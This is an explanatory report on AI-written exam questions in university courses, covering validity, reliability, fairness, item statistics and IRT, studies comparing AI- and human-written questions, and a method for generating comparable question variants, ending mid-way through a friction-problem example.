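# AI-generated exam questions in university courses: validity, fairness and instructor review

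## What AI-written exam questions are and what makes an exam valid and fair

An AI-written exam question is one drafted by a large language model (LLM), an AI system that produces text from a written instruction. University instructors use LLMs to write new questions from their course materials and to rewrite existing ones so that students can receive different exams. They do this mainly to save time. Creating suitable questions takes hours or even days, according to *Assessing the Quality of AI-Generated Exams* (Isley, Gilbert and colleagues, 2025). An instructor who wants several comparable exams has to repeat much of that work for each one. Judging whether the AI-written questions are good requires some terms from educational measurement, the field that studies how tests work.

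### The parts of a question

Most research on generating questions by computer concerns multiple choice. Here is a short example:

> You toss a fair coin three times. What is the probability of getting exactly two heads?
> A. 1/8  B. 1/4  C. 3/8  D. 1/2

The text that poses the problem is the stem, and the four answers below it are the options. The key is the option the instructor records as correct. Here it is C, because three of the eight equally likely sequences contain exactly two heads. The wrong options are distractors, and a good distractor is one that a particular misunderstanding would produce. A student who calculates the chance of one sequence but forgets that the heads can fall in three different orders gets A, and one who reads "exactly two" as "at least two" gets D. If nobody finds B tempting, the question effectively has three options, and a guesser's chance of being right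 rises from one in four to one in three.

Instructors often store questions in a question bank and draw each exam from it. Questions meant to test the same thing at the same difficulty are variants of one another, and a student's version of the exam is the complete set of variants that student receives.

### Three ways of producing questions

**Templates.** Long before LLMs, programs produced exam questions by filling gaps in templates written by people. Isley and colleagues give a very simple example, "a + b = ?", where the program replaces a and b with numbers. The coin question would become "You toss a fair coin *n* times. What is the probability of getting exactly *k* heads?" The program computes the key from a formula, so every key is correct if the formula is correct. For five tosses and two heads, the key is 5/16.

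Building the template is the hard part. Burke (2025), in *AI-Assisted Exam Variant Generation*, says it takes both programming skill and training in measurement, which is why templates have stayed largely with researchers and specialised testing teams. The builder also has to decide which changes matter. Changing the number of tosses is a structural variation, because it affects how a student solves the problem. Swapping the coin for a family with three children is a contextual variation, because it changes the story but is supposed to leave the solution the same. (Burke uses the older terms "radicals" and "incidentals".) However, a student who has practised only with coins may not see that the family problem is the same one.

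**New questions from course materials.** Isley and colleagues gave o3-mini, an OpenAI model, each course's description and syllabus along with earlier homework or exams. The model wrote one multiple-choice question at a time. A separate prompt had the same model label each question "good" or "bad", and some of the labelled questions were added to the writing prompt as examples. This cycle continued until there were 20 good questions. A final check removed any question on which the model's answer differed from the recorded one, and the ten questions that the model rated hardest became the exam. One rejected question tested course policy rather than biochemistry, asking students which mistake would get their lab report returned ungraded, a detail found in the course materials.

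In spring 2025, Burke used ChatGPT to write variants of existing questions for parallel exams in two undergraduate business courses at Franklin University Switzerland. The instructor first fixed the features that set the difficulty, such as the exact range of data students had to analyse, and then had the LLM write variants within those limits. Some drafts needed correction because the LLM proposed broad time intervals where the task needed precise dates, or set filtering thresholds that left students with no usable data. An LLM does not derive the answer key from a formula, and only the instructions it is given and the instructor's checks keep the difficulty consistent.

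### Validity, reliability and fairness

The usual reference for these three terms is *The Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*. Three American organisations have published it jointly since 1966: the National Council on Measurement in Education (NCME), the American Psychological Association and, for education researchers, the American Educational Research Association (AERA). The current edition dates from 2014. A revision is under way, and AERA announced its committee in June 2024 (*Members of the Joint Committee for the Revision of the Standards*), but no new edition had appeared as of December 2026. Zahner, Steedle and colleagues report in *Results from NCME Survey on Revisions to the Standards* that respondents wanted the revision to address AI and automation.

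In the Standards, validity is the degree to which evidence and theory support a particular interpretation of test scores for a particular use, so it is a mistake to speak of "the validity of the test". An exam may support the conclusion that a student has learned what the course taught but still be a poor guide to whether that student is ready for the next course. This distinction matters more as scores gain more uses. Brookhart and DePascale (2025), in *Assessment to Inform Teaching and Learning*, trace a rising expectation since the 1980s that every assessment, even one designed for another purpose, should inform teaching. An instructor who uses a final exam both to grade students and to decide what to reteach next year needs evidence for each use.

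Scores can mislead because the exam measures too little or because it also measures something it shouldn't. A probability exam that contains only calculations doesn't test whether students can recognise which calculation a situation calls for. The Standards' term for this is construct underrepresentation, where the "construct" is whatever the test is meant to measure. If the same exam sets each calculation in a long story, slow readers lose marks because of their reading, which is called construct-irrelevant variance.

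The easiest evidence of validity to gather for a course exam is its content. The instructor lists what the course taught and checks that the questions cover it in sensible proportion and include nothing students had no chance to learn. Evidence can also come from how students reach their answers. A question meant to test reasoning does not do so if most of the class answers it by repeating a procedure from last week's practice sheet.

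Reliability is about consistency. Lee and Harris (2025), in *Reliability in Educational Measurement*, describe it in terms of replications: imagine the same student taking many comparable exams, with nothing learned or forgotten in between. The average of those scores is the student's true score, and the gap between the true score and the score on any one exam is measurement error. Across a class,

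reliability = variance of true scores ÷ variance of observed scores.

If exam scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, their variance is 100. If 80 of that comes from real differences between students, the reliability is 0.80. The other 20 is error variance, and its square root, about 4.5 points, is the standard error of measurement, which is the typical distance between a student's score and true score.

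Lee and Harris stress that someone has to decide what counts as a replication. Coefficient alpha, a commonly used reliability statistic, requires only one sitting of one exam, so it misses whatever would have changed on another day. It can also miss differences between versions. For example, reliability could be 0.80 within each of five versions even if one version was ten points harder than the rest. The Standards treat such differences, when unadjusted, as systematic error, along with wrong answer keys, and count them against validity rather than reliability.

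Fairness, for the Standards, is "a fundamental validity issue", and ETS, the American testing organisation, likewise builds its definition of fairness on validity. Rodriguez and Thurlow (2025), in *Realizing Fairness Through Accessibility for All Test Takers and for Specific Groups*, set out the four views of fairness in the Standards:

- equal treatment during the testing process;
- absence of measurement bias;
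- access to what the test measures, so that nothing irrelevant stops students from showing what they know;
- validity of the interpretation of each individual's score.

On this account, a fair test measures the same thing for everyone, and a given score means the same whoever earned it. Giving everyone identical questions does not guarantee this, because a question about baseball statistics may test probability for one student and knowledge of baseball for another. A question shows differential item functioning (DIF) when students in one group find it harder than equally able students in another. If an exam has several versions, a student's score can also depend on which version they happen to get. An instructor can check for this before handing out the versions, by asking whether every student has the same expected score, or afterwards, by asking whether a particular version helped or harmed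 the student who took it.

### Difficulty and discrimination

After students answer, an instructor can compute two simple statistics for each question. Difficulty is the proportion of students who answered correctly, so a higher number means an easier question. Discrimination is the correlation between answering the question correctly and the score on the rest of the test. That score excludes the question because including it would partly correlate the question with itself.

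The answers below are invented, with 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.

| Student | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 | Q4 | Q5 | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| D | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| E | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| F | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| **Difficulty** | 0.83 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.17 | 0.50 | |
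| **Discrimination** | 0.42 | 0.43 | 0.73 | 0.23 | −0.62 | |

Take Q3. Three of the six students got it right, so its difficulty is 0.50. On the other four questions those three students scored 3, 2 and 3, an average of 2.67, while the three who got Q3 wrong scored 2, 2 and 1, an average of 1.67. For a question marked right or wrong, the correlation is

r = (M₁ − M₀) ÷ s × √(p(1 − p)),

where M₁ and M₀ are those two averages, s is the standard deviation of all six rest-of-test scores (here 0.69) and p is the difficulty. That gives 1.00 ÷ 0.69 × 0.50, or about 0.73.

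Q5 is as difficult as Q3 but is a much worse question. The three students who got it right averaged 1.33 on the other four questions, while the three who got it wrong averaged 3.00, so its discrimination is −0.62. Negative values like this often result from a wrong answer key or a stem that good students read in a way the author did not intend. With six students, it could also be chance.

### The Rasch and two-parameter models

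Proportion correct depends on who happened to sit the exam: a question that half of a strong class answers correctly would look harder in a weak class. Item response theory (IRT) deals with this by estimating the students' abilities and the questions' difficulties together, from the same answers. Its simplest version is the Rasch model:

P(correct) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θ − β))

Here θ (theta) is the student's ability, β (beta) is the question's difficulty on the same scale, and e is a constant, about 2.718. The student's chance of answering correctly depends only on the gap between θ and β, and is 50% when they are equal. Isley and colleagues set the scale so that student ability has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. On that scale, a student one standard deviation above average (θ = 1) has a probability of 1 ÷ (1 + e^−1) = 1 ÷ 1.368, or 0.73, of correctly answering a question of average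 difficulty (β = 0).

The Rasch model assumes that every question separates students equally sharply. The two-parameter model, which Isley and colleagues used, drops that assumption and gives each question its own discrimination, α (alpha):

P(correct) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−α(θ − β))

With α = 1, the formula reduces to the Rasch model. With α = 2, the same student's chance rises to 0.88, and the chance of a student one standard deviation below average falls from 0.27 to 0.12. Neither formula accounts for guessing. In both, a very weak student's chance approaches zero, although a blind guess on a four-option question is right a quarter of the time.

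IRT also shows that an exam can measure some students more precisely than others. Each question contributes information equal to α²P(1 − P), where P is the student's probability of answering correctly. If these contributions total I, the exam's reliability at that level of ability is I ÷ (1 + I). For an average student, ten questions with α = 2 and β = 0 give I = 10 and a reliability of 0.91. For a student two standard deviations above average, who gets nearly all of them right, the reliability is only 0.41. An exam made up entirely of questions of medium difficulty therefore poorly separates the top grades.

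### How a course exam differs from a standardised test

Most of these methods were developed for large testing programmes, and the book *Classroom Assessment and Educational Measurement* is largely about the adaptations they need before they are useful in a classroom. The obvious problem is that classes are small. In the study by Isley and colleagues, 1,208 students sat AI-written exams, but they were spread over 71 classes, about 17 per class. With 17 students, the standard error of a difficulty of 0.50 is 0.12, so a question that looks middling might really be fairly easy or fairly hard. Discrimination estimates are even less precise, and in a class of 30 an observed value of 0.30 is compatible with anything from about −0.1 to 0.6. Splitting the class among several variants leaves even fewer answers to each. Isley and colleagues could fit the two-parameter model because they pooled all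 the classes and used a statistical method that draws on data from all the questions to estimate each one's parameters. A lone instructor with 40 questions and 40 students would have to estimate 80 question parameters, and would usually do better with the simple statistics.

Makers of standardised tests also try their questions out on students before the answers count, and drop the ones that work poorly. Course exams normally have no such trial. An instructor who tried the questions out on this year's class would reveal them before the exam, so the first students to answer a question are graded on it. Often one person both writes the exam and decides what the right answers are. Burke adds that few teachers have the training or time to design questions the way testing organisations do.

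The instructor has the advantage of knowing what the class was taught, so they can easily gather evidence from content, and this evidence can be quite strong. On a new course exam, it may be nearly all the evidence available before grades go out.

### Why the stakes matter

The amount of evidence needed depends on how the scores will be used. Rodriguez and Thurlow ask for more rigorous evidence of fairness as the stakes rise. The Standards say the same of reliability, adding that modest precision may be enough when other information will corroborate a decision or when an error is easy to reverse.

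A practice quiz carries no marks, so an instructor can reasonably use it after checking that the questions are on topic and the answer keys are right. Isley and colleagues warn that students readily absorb errors in their teaching materials, so students could learn a mistake from a faulty key even when the quiz is only for practice.

A bad question on a graded quiz can lose students marks, though usually not many. If a ten-question quiz counts for 2% of the course grade, one bad question changes the final mark by 0.2 points out of 100, and the other quizzes tend to dilute the error. On a 40-question final exam worth half the grade, one bad question changes the mark by 1.25 points, and there is no later exam to make up for it.

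Reliability matters more on the final for the same reason. On the exam with a standard error of 4.5 points, a student whose true score is 3 points above the pass mark fails about one time in four if the errors are normally distributed. Raising the reliability from 0.80 to 0.90 cuts the risk to about one in six, which is still high for someone who knows enough to pass.

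## How AI-written questions perform when students answer them

Researchers usually evaluate AI-written questions by asking experts to rate them. Kıyak, Kaya and Emekli (2026), in *Validity of AI-generated multiple-choice questions in medical education*, reviewed 71 studies from 24 countries, most of which relied on expert review. Fewer studies measure how students do on the questions, and most of those find AI-written questions about as hard as human-written ones, or easier. Results are mixed on discrimination, which is how well a question separates strong students from weak ones. In some studies AI-written questions discriminate as well as human-written ones, and in others they do so clearly less well.

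### A field study in 91 college classes

In the largest of these studies, by Isley and colleagues, o3-mini wrote exams from each course's materials, with one prompt for writing the questions and another for judging them. The writing prompt began with five sample questions from a 2012 practice exam in Advanced Placement (AP) Statistics, a course through which American high-school students can earn college credit. Isley and colleagues told the model to write problems that needed several steps of reasoning, base the wrong answer choices on common misconceptions, and aim for an average score of about 50%.

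The judging prompt ruled out questions that were about course logistics, covered concepts missing from the course materials, repeated earlier questions, or needed calculations too long to do mentally. It also ruled out questions that only require putting numbers into a formula. The prompt's example describes a newspaper that averages 1.2 misprints per 1,000 words and asks for the probability of exactly four, which any student who has memorised the Poisson formula can answer. The procedure did not include human editing of the questions.

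Isley and colleagues recruited 182 classes at American colleges for spring 2025. They dropped classes with few participating students or a course that did not suit an exam, and another 30 whose exams they had assembled by hand while piloting the study. That left 91 classes with 1,686 students. Near the end of the semester, 71 of the classes took a ten-question exam that the model had written for their course. The study's 20 statistics classes instead took ten questions that o3-mini had selected from the AP practice exam to fit each course. Neither students nor instructors knew where the questions came from. All the students had taken the same test of general quantitative reasoning at the start of the semester, so Isley and colleagues could place both groups on one ability scale.

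| | AI-written exams | AP Statistics questions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Classes | 71 | 20 |
| Students | 1,208 | 478 |
| Answers correct | 60% | 39% |
| Mean difficulty (β) | −0.45 | 0.35 |
| Mean discrimination (α) | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| Peak reliability | 0.79 | 0.72 |
| Ability at which reliability peaks (θ) | −0.51 | 0.32 |

The AI-written questions were clearly easier, even though the model kept only the ten it rated hardest out of at least 20. The difference in difficulty (β) is 0.79 standard deviations of student ability, with a 95% interval from 0.65 to 0.94. The difference in discrimination is much less certain. Isley and colleagues estimate it at 0.09 in favour of the AI-written questions, but the interval runs from −0.09 to 0.25, so there may be no difference.

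The reliability figures describe each exam at the ability level it measures best, and this peak is higher if all the questions are about equally difficult. Ten questions with α = 1.2 and identical difficulty would provide peak information of 10 × 1.2² × 0.25 = 3.6. The AP exams averaged only 2.61, which suggests that their questions were spread over a wider range of difficulty. The AI-written exams averaged 3.85, close to the 4.2 that ten identical questions with α = 1.3 would provide, so part of their advantage comes from being more uniform. This uniformity is a disadvantage when measuring the strongest students. The AI-written exams were more informative only for students less than 0.75 standard deviations above average. For the rest, roughly the top quarter, the AP questions did at least as well.

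Even at the ability level it measured most precisely, an AI-written exam had a standard error of about half a standard deviation of ability (1 ÷ √3.85 = 0.51, where 3.85 is the peak test information). A ten-question exam with that much error is too imprecise to decide a course grade by itself, whoever wrote it.

### How far the field study can be trusted

The main weakness is that Isley and colleagues did not assign the exams at random. Only statistics classes took the AP questions, so any difference in results between the exams could come from differences between statistics and other subjects. The statistics students may have scored 39% because the questions were hard or because they had learned less of what the questions covered. The test at the start of the semester helps only partly, because the statistical model assumes that each student's ability stayed the same until the end. If the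 statistics classes improved more or less than the others, the comparison is biased. The model also treats skills such as quantitative reasoning and knowledge of programming languages as one ability.

The AP questions are also an odd substitute for an instructor's own questions. Professional test developers wrote them for high-school students across the country, and an LLM then picked the ones that seemed to fit each college course. An instructor's questions might fit the course better or be less polished. The study supports the claim that AI-written questions can perform like reasonably good standardised ones, but it did not compare them with instructors' own exams. It also used only 24 AP questions in total, so a few unusual ones could have shifted the averages.

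Instructors could set the exam in class or as homework, and Isley and colleagues pooled the results. Students working at home could look up answers or ask a chatbot, which would make the questions seem easier than they were. Looking up answers could also inflate discrimination (how well a question separates stronger students from weaker ones) if the students who did so would have scored well anyway.

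None of the AI-written questions had low discrimination, compared with two of the 24 AP questions, but this does not show that the procedure produces no bad questions. A typical AI-written question had answers from only about 17 students, while the average AP question had about 200. When a question has few answers, the statistical method pulls the estimate of its discrimination towards the average for all questions, so a bad AI-written question would look fairly ordinary.

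Isley and colleagues printed a sample exam for a course on programming languages. One question asks which design best supports "lazy evaluation and dynamic dispatch", and only one of the four options mentions dynamic dispatch. A student who has never heard of either term could find the likely answer by matching the words.

Isley and colleagues did not run a version of the study without the judging step, so it is also unclear how much that step helped. A single well-written prompt might have done just as well.

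### Lecturers' approval and students' answers

*Looks good on paper* describes two studies of PREPARE, an LLM-based workflow for writing multiple-choice questions. It probably comes from the University of Bern's *PREPARE* project, which began in 2024 and aims to turn lecture recordings and slides into practice questions. In the first study, 109 university lecturers judged the AI-written questions to be about as good as human-written ones, and 45% of the questions they chose for a mock exam were AI-written. In the second study, 336 first-year students took tests that contained both kinds of question, and the AI-written ones performed worse overall.

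One plausible explanation is the distractors, the wrong answers offered alongside the right one. A lecturer who reads a question can see whether it is on topic, clear and correct, but can less easily see whether the distractors will tempt anyone. Suppose half the class knows the answer and the other half guesses. With three tempting distractors, a guesser is right a quarter of the time, so 62.5% of the class answers correctly. If two of the distractors are so implausible that even guessers avoid them, the figure rises to 75%, and the question looks easier even though no more students know the answer. It also separates students less well, because those who know the answer outscore the guessers by 50 percentage points instead of 75.

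Ouazzani (2026), in *Psychometric comparison of AI-assisted and traditional assessment item development*, analysed a field test for the first part of the Certified Internal Auditor (CIA) exam, an international professional qualification. The AI-assisted questions were consistently easier than the traditionally written ones, even after Ouazzani accounted for differences between regions, and a smaller share of their distractors worked. Discrimination was comparable, though, so weaker distractors do not always measurably reduce it. In *From Model to Classroom* (2025), an evaluation of AI-written questions in Portuguese, students also chose a wider range of the human-written distractors. The human-written questions were slightly harder and more discriminating too, but those differences were not statistically significant.

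Experts sometimes do notice that AI-written questions are worse. IEA (2025), the organisation that runs the international school tests known as TIMSS, mixed LLM-written questions with real TIMSS questions. It corrected obvious errors such as misspellings and removed repeats, but made no other changes to the LLM-written questions. Many of these were of high quality, but overall subject experts rated them less suitable than the TIMSS questions, and they also performed less well when students answered them. A more elaborate workflow like PREPARE may mostly remove the faults that a reader can see.

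Passing an instructor's review is therefore only weak evidence that a question will discriminate well between stronger and weaker students. Review is still necessary because it can catch a wrong answer key before students lose marks.

### Comparisons within a single exam

A good way to compare AI-written and human-written questions is to have the same students answer both in one exam. *Fine-Tuned Large Language Models for Generating Multiple-Choice Questions in Anesthesiology*, by Hölzing, Meynhardt and colleagues, reports on a regular exam that 157 medical students took in Würzburg, Germany. Senior faculty wrote 15 of the 30 questions and an LLM wrote the other 15. The researchers had fine-tuned the LLM (trained it further) on several hundred examples based on lecture slides, past exams, national learning objectives and faculty publications. The paper names the model as GPT-4 in the abstract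 but GPT-3.5-Turbo in the methods section. An education specialist reviewed all the questions, and students did not know which ones the LLM had written.

On average, students answered 79% of the AI-written questions correctly and 81% of the faculty's. The researchers calculated a discrimination index, which is the proportion of correct answers among the top 27% of students minus the proportion among the bottom 27%. It averaged 0.08 for the AI-written questions and 0.09 for the faculty's. On the scale that Hölzing and colleagues use, an index below 0.20 is poor, and all but one of the AI-written questions and all but two of the faculty's were in that range.

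The two sets of questions were about equal, but neither separated students well, partly because the exam was easy. More than 90% of the students correctly answered each of nine faculty questions and six AI-written ones. If 95% of a class answers a question correctly, its discrimination index cannot exceed 0.05 ÷ 0.27, or about 0.19, even if every wrong answer comes from the bottom group. An easy exam is therefore poorly suited to comparing discrimination, because hardly any question can score high, though it can make sense if the aim is to confirm that everyone knows the essentials.

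The analysis also treated faculty and AI-written questions slightly differently. Hölzing and colleagues removed one faculty question because its discrimination index was −0.22, the lowest on the exam, which left 29 questions, but they kept three AI-written questions with negative values. Including the faculty question would lower the faculty average from 0.09 to about 0.07, which would not change the conclusion.

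*Assessing the Utility of AI Versus Human-Created MCQs in Pediatric Medical Education* reported a less favourable result from a test of 159 fourth-year medical students. The discrimination index averaged 0.19 for AI-written questions and 0.29 for human-written ones, a statistically significant difference. The gap was smaller between the top five questions of each kind, which averaged 0.44 for AI and 0.49 for humans, than between the bottom five, which averaged −0.07 and 0.11. Three of about 25 AI-written questions had negative discrimination, meaning that weaker students did better on them than stronger ones. At that rate, an exam of 40 AI-written questions would contain about five such questions.

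This pattern is more encouraging than the averages suggest, because dropping the worst questions would remove much of the gap, although it is hard for instructors to identify those questions before the exam.

An older comparison found similar results. For *Large language models in medical education* (2024), Laupichler, Rother and colleagues gave students a practice test before a neurophysiology exam in summer 2023, with 25 questions written by ChatGPT and 25 by an experienced medical educator. The two sets were similarly difficult, but ChatGPT's questions were worse at distinguishing stronger students from weaker ones, according to the summary by Hölzing and colleagues.

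### What "no significant difference" can hide

Several of these studies found no significant difference between AI-written and human-written questions. This does not prove that the two are equally good, because a small study can miss a real difference. The number of questions, rather than the number of students, often limits these studies. In Würzburg, 157 students answered the exam, but the study compared only 15 questions with 14, and questions on the same exam vary a great deal in difficulty. With so few questions, a difference in average difficulty had to be about 20 percentage points for the study to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

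Two more sources help show the range of uncertainty. *Psychometric properties and detectability of GPT-4o–generated multiple-choice questions compared with human-authored items* covers 24 pairs of questions in a preparatory exam at the University of Cologne. In each pair, GPT-4o wrote one question and a person wrote the other on the same topic. The systematic review *The use of large language models in generating multiple choice questions* pools two studies of GPT-3.5 that measured discrimination as a correlation.

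| Study | Measure | AI minus human | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Isley and colleagues | Discrimination (α) | 0.09 | −0.09 to 0.25 |
| Hölzing and colleagues | Discrimination index | −0.01 | −0.08 to 0.06 |
| *Assessing the Utility of AI Versus Human-Created MCQs* | Discrimination index | −0.10 | −0.19 to −0.01 |
| *The use of large language models* | Discrimination (correlation) | −0.05 | −0.21 to 0.11 |
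| Hölzing and colleagues | Proportion correct | −0.02 | −0.16 to 0.12 |
| *Psychometric properties and detectability* | Proportion correct | 0.02 | −0.10 to 0.14 |

The intervals for Würzburg, Cologne and the paediatrics test are approximations calculated from the published averages, standard deviations and test statistics. The discrimination measures use different scales, so their values cannot be compared directly.

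Students in the Cologne study answered 67% of the AI-written questions correctly and 65% of the human-written ones. The confidence interval is wide enough that GPT-4o's questions could typically be 10 points harder or 14 points easier, and 10 points is a whole letter grade on many grading scales. An 80% chance of detecting a 5-point difference would require about 250 questions of each kind, assuming that question difficulty has a standard deviation of 20 points, roughly as in Cologne. Recruiting more students would not make up for having too few questions.

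The pooled result for GPT-3.5 is even less informative. Its interval ranges from a serious disadvantage to a clear advantage, and the review rates the certainty of the evidence as very low.

*Algorithm Aversion Towards AI-Generated Multiple-Choice Questions*, though a small study, found that the AI-written questions were much easier, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.001). Discrimination did not differ significantly. Ouazzani found the same combination in the certification exam.

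### A randomised trial of exam assembly

In *AI-Enhanced Exam Generator Program*, Láng, Kovács and Dömsödi (2026) assigned students to exams at random, which Isley and colleagues had not done. Their trial involved 107 students who took two business intelligence exams at Corvinus University of Budapest in autumn 2024. Both groups' questions came from the same bank, which combined questions from old exams with questions that a tool called PrepAI generated from the course textbook. The instructor had filtered out PrepAI questions that were too simple, ambiguous, repetitive or irrelevant. The trial cannot show whether AI-written questions are better or worse than human-written ones, because both groups could get AI-written questions.

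The trial compared two ways of choosing questions from the bank. For 53 students, the instructor sorted the bank by topic and difficulty into small groups of questions, and the exam software drew one at random from each group. For the other 54, a program called EGAL+ chose the questions. EGAL+ requires a difficulty rating from 1 to 5 for each question and a score from 0 to 10 for how desirable it is to have any two questions in the same exam. The instructor gave a 0 to pairs of questions about the same data-mining process, so that no student would get two of them. The program then searches for exams that have high scores, differ from each other as much as possible and have the same total difficulty.

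Students' marks were similar under both methods. After adjusting for whether students were retaking the course and how often they opened the course materials, Láng and colleagues estimated that the EGAL+ group scored 0.13 points higher on the ten multiple-choice questions in the first exam and 0.16 points lower in the second. On the second exam's essays, worth 20 points, the EGAL+ group scored 1.2 points higher. None of these differences was statistically significant, but the interval for the essay difference was roughly −0.8 to 3.2 points, so the trial does not rule out a difference large enough to matter to students.

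Láng and colleagues also conclude that the EGAL+ exams were of higher quality. They measured quality with the same formula that EGAL+ is designed to maximise, so this mainly confirms that the program works. The time saved may matter more to instructors. The course leader estimated that preparing the exams took about 15 minutes with EGAL+, compared with 2.5 hours before. The estimate excludes the work of building the bank and filling in the scores, which saves time overall only if the instructor reuses the bank for several years.

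### Why the results differ

The quality of the human-written questions probably explains much of the difference between these results. IEA compared its AI-written questions with TIMSS questions, which are field-tested before they count. The Würzburg study used new questions by faculty trained in question writing, and most of those barely distinguished stronger students from weaker ones. The same AI-written questions could look poor in the first comparison and acceptable in the second. Instructors should therefore check how good their own questions are, which many have never done.

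Discrimination figures also depend on the students, because questions separate students more easily when the students differ a lot. Isley and colleagues pooled classes from dozens of colleges, while the Würzburg students were all in the same semester of one medical programme. The range of students affects AI-written and human-written questions alike, so it does not bias a comparison within one exam, but it makes comparing discrimination figures between studies misleading.

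The model and the instructions also vary between studies. Laupichler and colleagues used ChatGPT in 2023, Isley and colleagues used o3-mini, and GPT-4o wrote both the Cologne questions and the university course test in Warsaw and Vienna that *Evaluating LLM-Generated Q&A Test* (2025) describes. The Portuguese study tried several models, which makes it a fairer test of the model's influence than comparing separate studies. The questions from one combination of smaller models were the easiest and least discriminating, while those from GPT-4o and Gemma-2 came closer to the human-written ones, but these differences were small enough to be due to chance.

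All of these models are well behind the ones available in December 2026. Newer models should make fewer factual errors and mark fewer wrong answers as correct, so the older results may well underestimate them. It is less clear that newer models write better distractors, because that requires predicting students' mistakes, and a model that solves a problem easily can't necessarily predict how students will get it wrong.

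Human editing may also explain why results differ, but the evidence is mixed. The Cologne researchers checked each question, prompted GPT-4o again for only two of the 24 topics, and found that the AI-written questions were about as difficult as human-written ones. IEA left its questions almost unedited and got worse results than with real TIMSS questions. Yet Isley and colleagues got good results without any human editing. *Human-Edited Generative AI-Assisted Multiple-Choice Questions in Postgraduate Family Medicine*, a study from Singapore, found that edited questions had an average discrimination of 0.09, compared with 0.18 for questions by educators. These studies differ in too many other ways to show how much editing helps. A direct test would give students the same AI-written questions with and without edits.

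Finally, subject matter may affect how well the questions perform. Most direct comparisons come from medical education, where a question often tests whether a student knows a fact or can recognise a condition. In mathematics, a wrong answer can come from a specific slip in the calculation, which may be easier for an LLM to work out. Isley and colleagues cite a study by Bhandari and colleagues (2024) in which 207 people answered algebra questions outside the classroom, and the LLM-written questions discriminated slightly better than the human-written ones. However, a single study is limited evidence that subject matter makes a difference.

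### Which uses the evidence covers

The evidence best supports using AI-written questions for ungraded practice. Many of them work well, and a question that doesn't separate stronger from weaker students can still be useful for revision if it is correct. *Looks good on paper* also concludes that LLM-written questions may be useful for low-stakes practice but are not yet equal to instructors' questions. The main risk is a wrong answer key, and discrimination statistics are available only after students have answered the question, which is too late for those students.

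The evidence gives reasonable support for including some AI-written questions in a graded multiple-choice exam after review. Hölzing and colleagues used AI-written questions for half of a regular exam and found no sign that they were worse than the faculty's. The paediatrics test is a reason for more caution about the share of AI-written questions. If about one in eight has negative discrimination, a 40-question exam with ten AI-written questions would contain about one such question on average, and the other questions would dilute its effect.

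An exam made up entirely of AI-written questions is harder to justify when much of the course grade depends on it. The exams by Isley and colleagues were entirely AI-written, but they had only ten questions each and some students took them at home. They also measured the strongest students less precisely, which matters when deciding who gets the top grade. Ouazzani's study concerns a high-stakes exam, but its data came from a field test, which course instructors usually have to skip.

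Nearly all of this evidence is about multiple-choice questions. Isley and colleagues believe that their procedure would extend easily to short-answer and open-ended questions, but they did not test this. The Budapest exams included essay questions from a partly AI-written bank, but Láng and colleagues did not report separate results for the AI-written ones. An instructor in history or philosophy who wants an LLM to write essay questions has very little evidence to rely on. Essay questions avoid the problem of weak distractors, but they can be vague or allow good answers that the marking guide does not cover.

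The studies also compare averages across sets of questions, which is not enough for an instructor who wants to give each student a different version. Two sets of ten questions can both average 65% correct while individual questions range from 40% to 90%. If one student's version contains more of the hard questions, that student is at a disadvantage even if AI-written questions are of normal difficulty on average.

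## Generating questions and comparable versions of them

An instructor who wants to give each student a different version of an exam needs matching variants of each question. Instructors usually build a bank of variants for each question and draw one from each bank for every student. Researchers call these variants isomorphic, meaning that they have the same form.

Researchers don't all agree on what two problems must share to be isomorphic. For many physics-education researchers, students must need the same core concepts or principles to solve both, as Wu and Ismaili (2026) explain in *Reliable isomorphic physics problem generation with large language models*. Liu, Murch and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Generation and Validation of Isomorphic Physics Problems with GenAI*, also require the same solution structure. The stricter definition is better for exams, because two problems on the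 same principle can take very different amounts of work.

### What can change between variants

Liu and colleagues control structural variation more tightly than contextual variation. The instructor has to keep structural changes, which affect the numerical values, the number of objects or their spatial arrangement, within precise limits. The LLM can vary the story and wording more freely, within limits set by students' reading level and cultural background.

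Older research on generating questions by computer sorts question features by their effect on difficulty. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (Peh, Dodgson and colleagues, 2026) defines radicals as the features that change a question's difficulty and incidentals as those that should not. Two questions are isomorphs if they differ only in incidentals.

The newer terms only partly match the older ones. Changing a mass from 12 kg to 14 kg is a structural variation, but it isn't a radical because it shouldn't make the problem harder. The limits are meant to keep structural variation from affecting difficulty. In the earlier coin question, a student can list all eight possible sequences of three tosses, but most students would need the formula for the 32 sequences of five. An instructor who wants equal difficulty could allow five, six or seven tosses, but not three.

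The two kinds of variation also depend on each other. If the story changes from a suitcase to a car, the mass has to change with it.

### A friction problem in seven steps

Liu and colleagues used ChatGPT and its ability to run Python code to build 29 banks, with 666 questions in total, for an introductory mechanics course. One bank contains 20 problems about friction, and their method for producing it has seven steps:

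1. Choose an original problem or type of problem. Here, a single angled force pushes or pulls an object across a rough surface at constant speed.
2. List its parts, which are the text, the known and unknown quantities, and the solution.
3. Decide what can vary and within what limits. The force can point upward or downward, at 10° to 60° from the horizontal. The unknown can be the mass, the force or the coefficient of friction, but never the angle, which would make the calculation more complex.
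4. Design a chain of prompts in which each prompt builds on the output of earlier ones.
5. Run the prompts and revise any that give poor results.
6. Combine the parts into complete problems.
7. Use an LLM to check that the problems are correct.

At least one physics lecturer then reviewed each bank.

Liu and colleagues used a chain of five prompts for the friction bank. In the first, they asked for ten scenes and the direction of the force in each, and gave examples such as a horse pulling a sledge on snow (upward) and a person pushing a couch across carpet (downward).

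The second prompt produced the numbers. ChatGPT picked a coefficient of friction between 0.1 and 0.9, an angle and a mass that suited the object, and generously estimated how much force the person, animal or machine could exert. It then calculated the force actually needed:

F = μmg ÷ (cos θ + μ sin θ)

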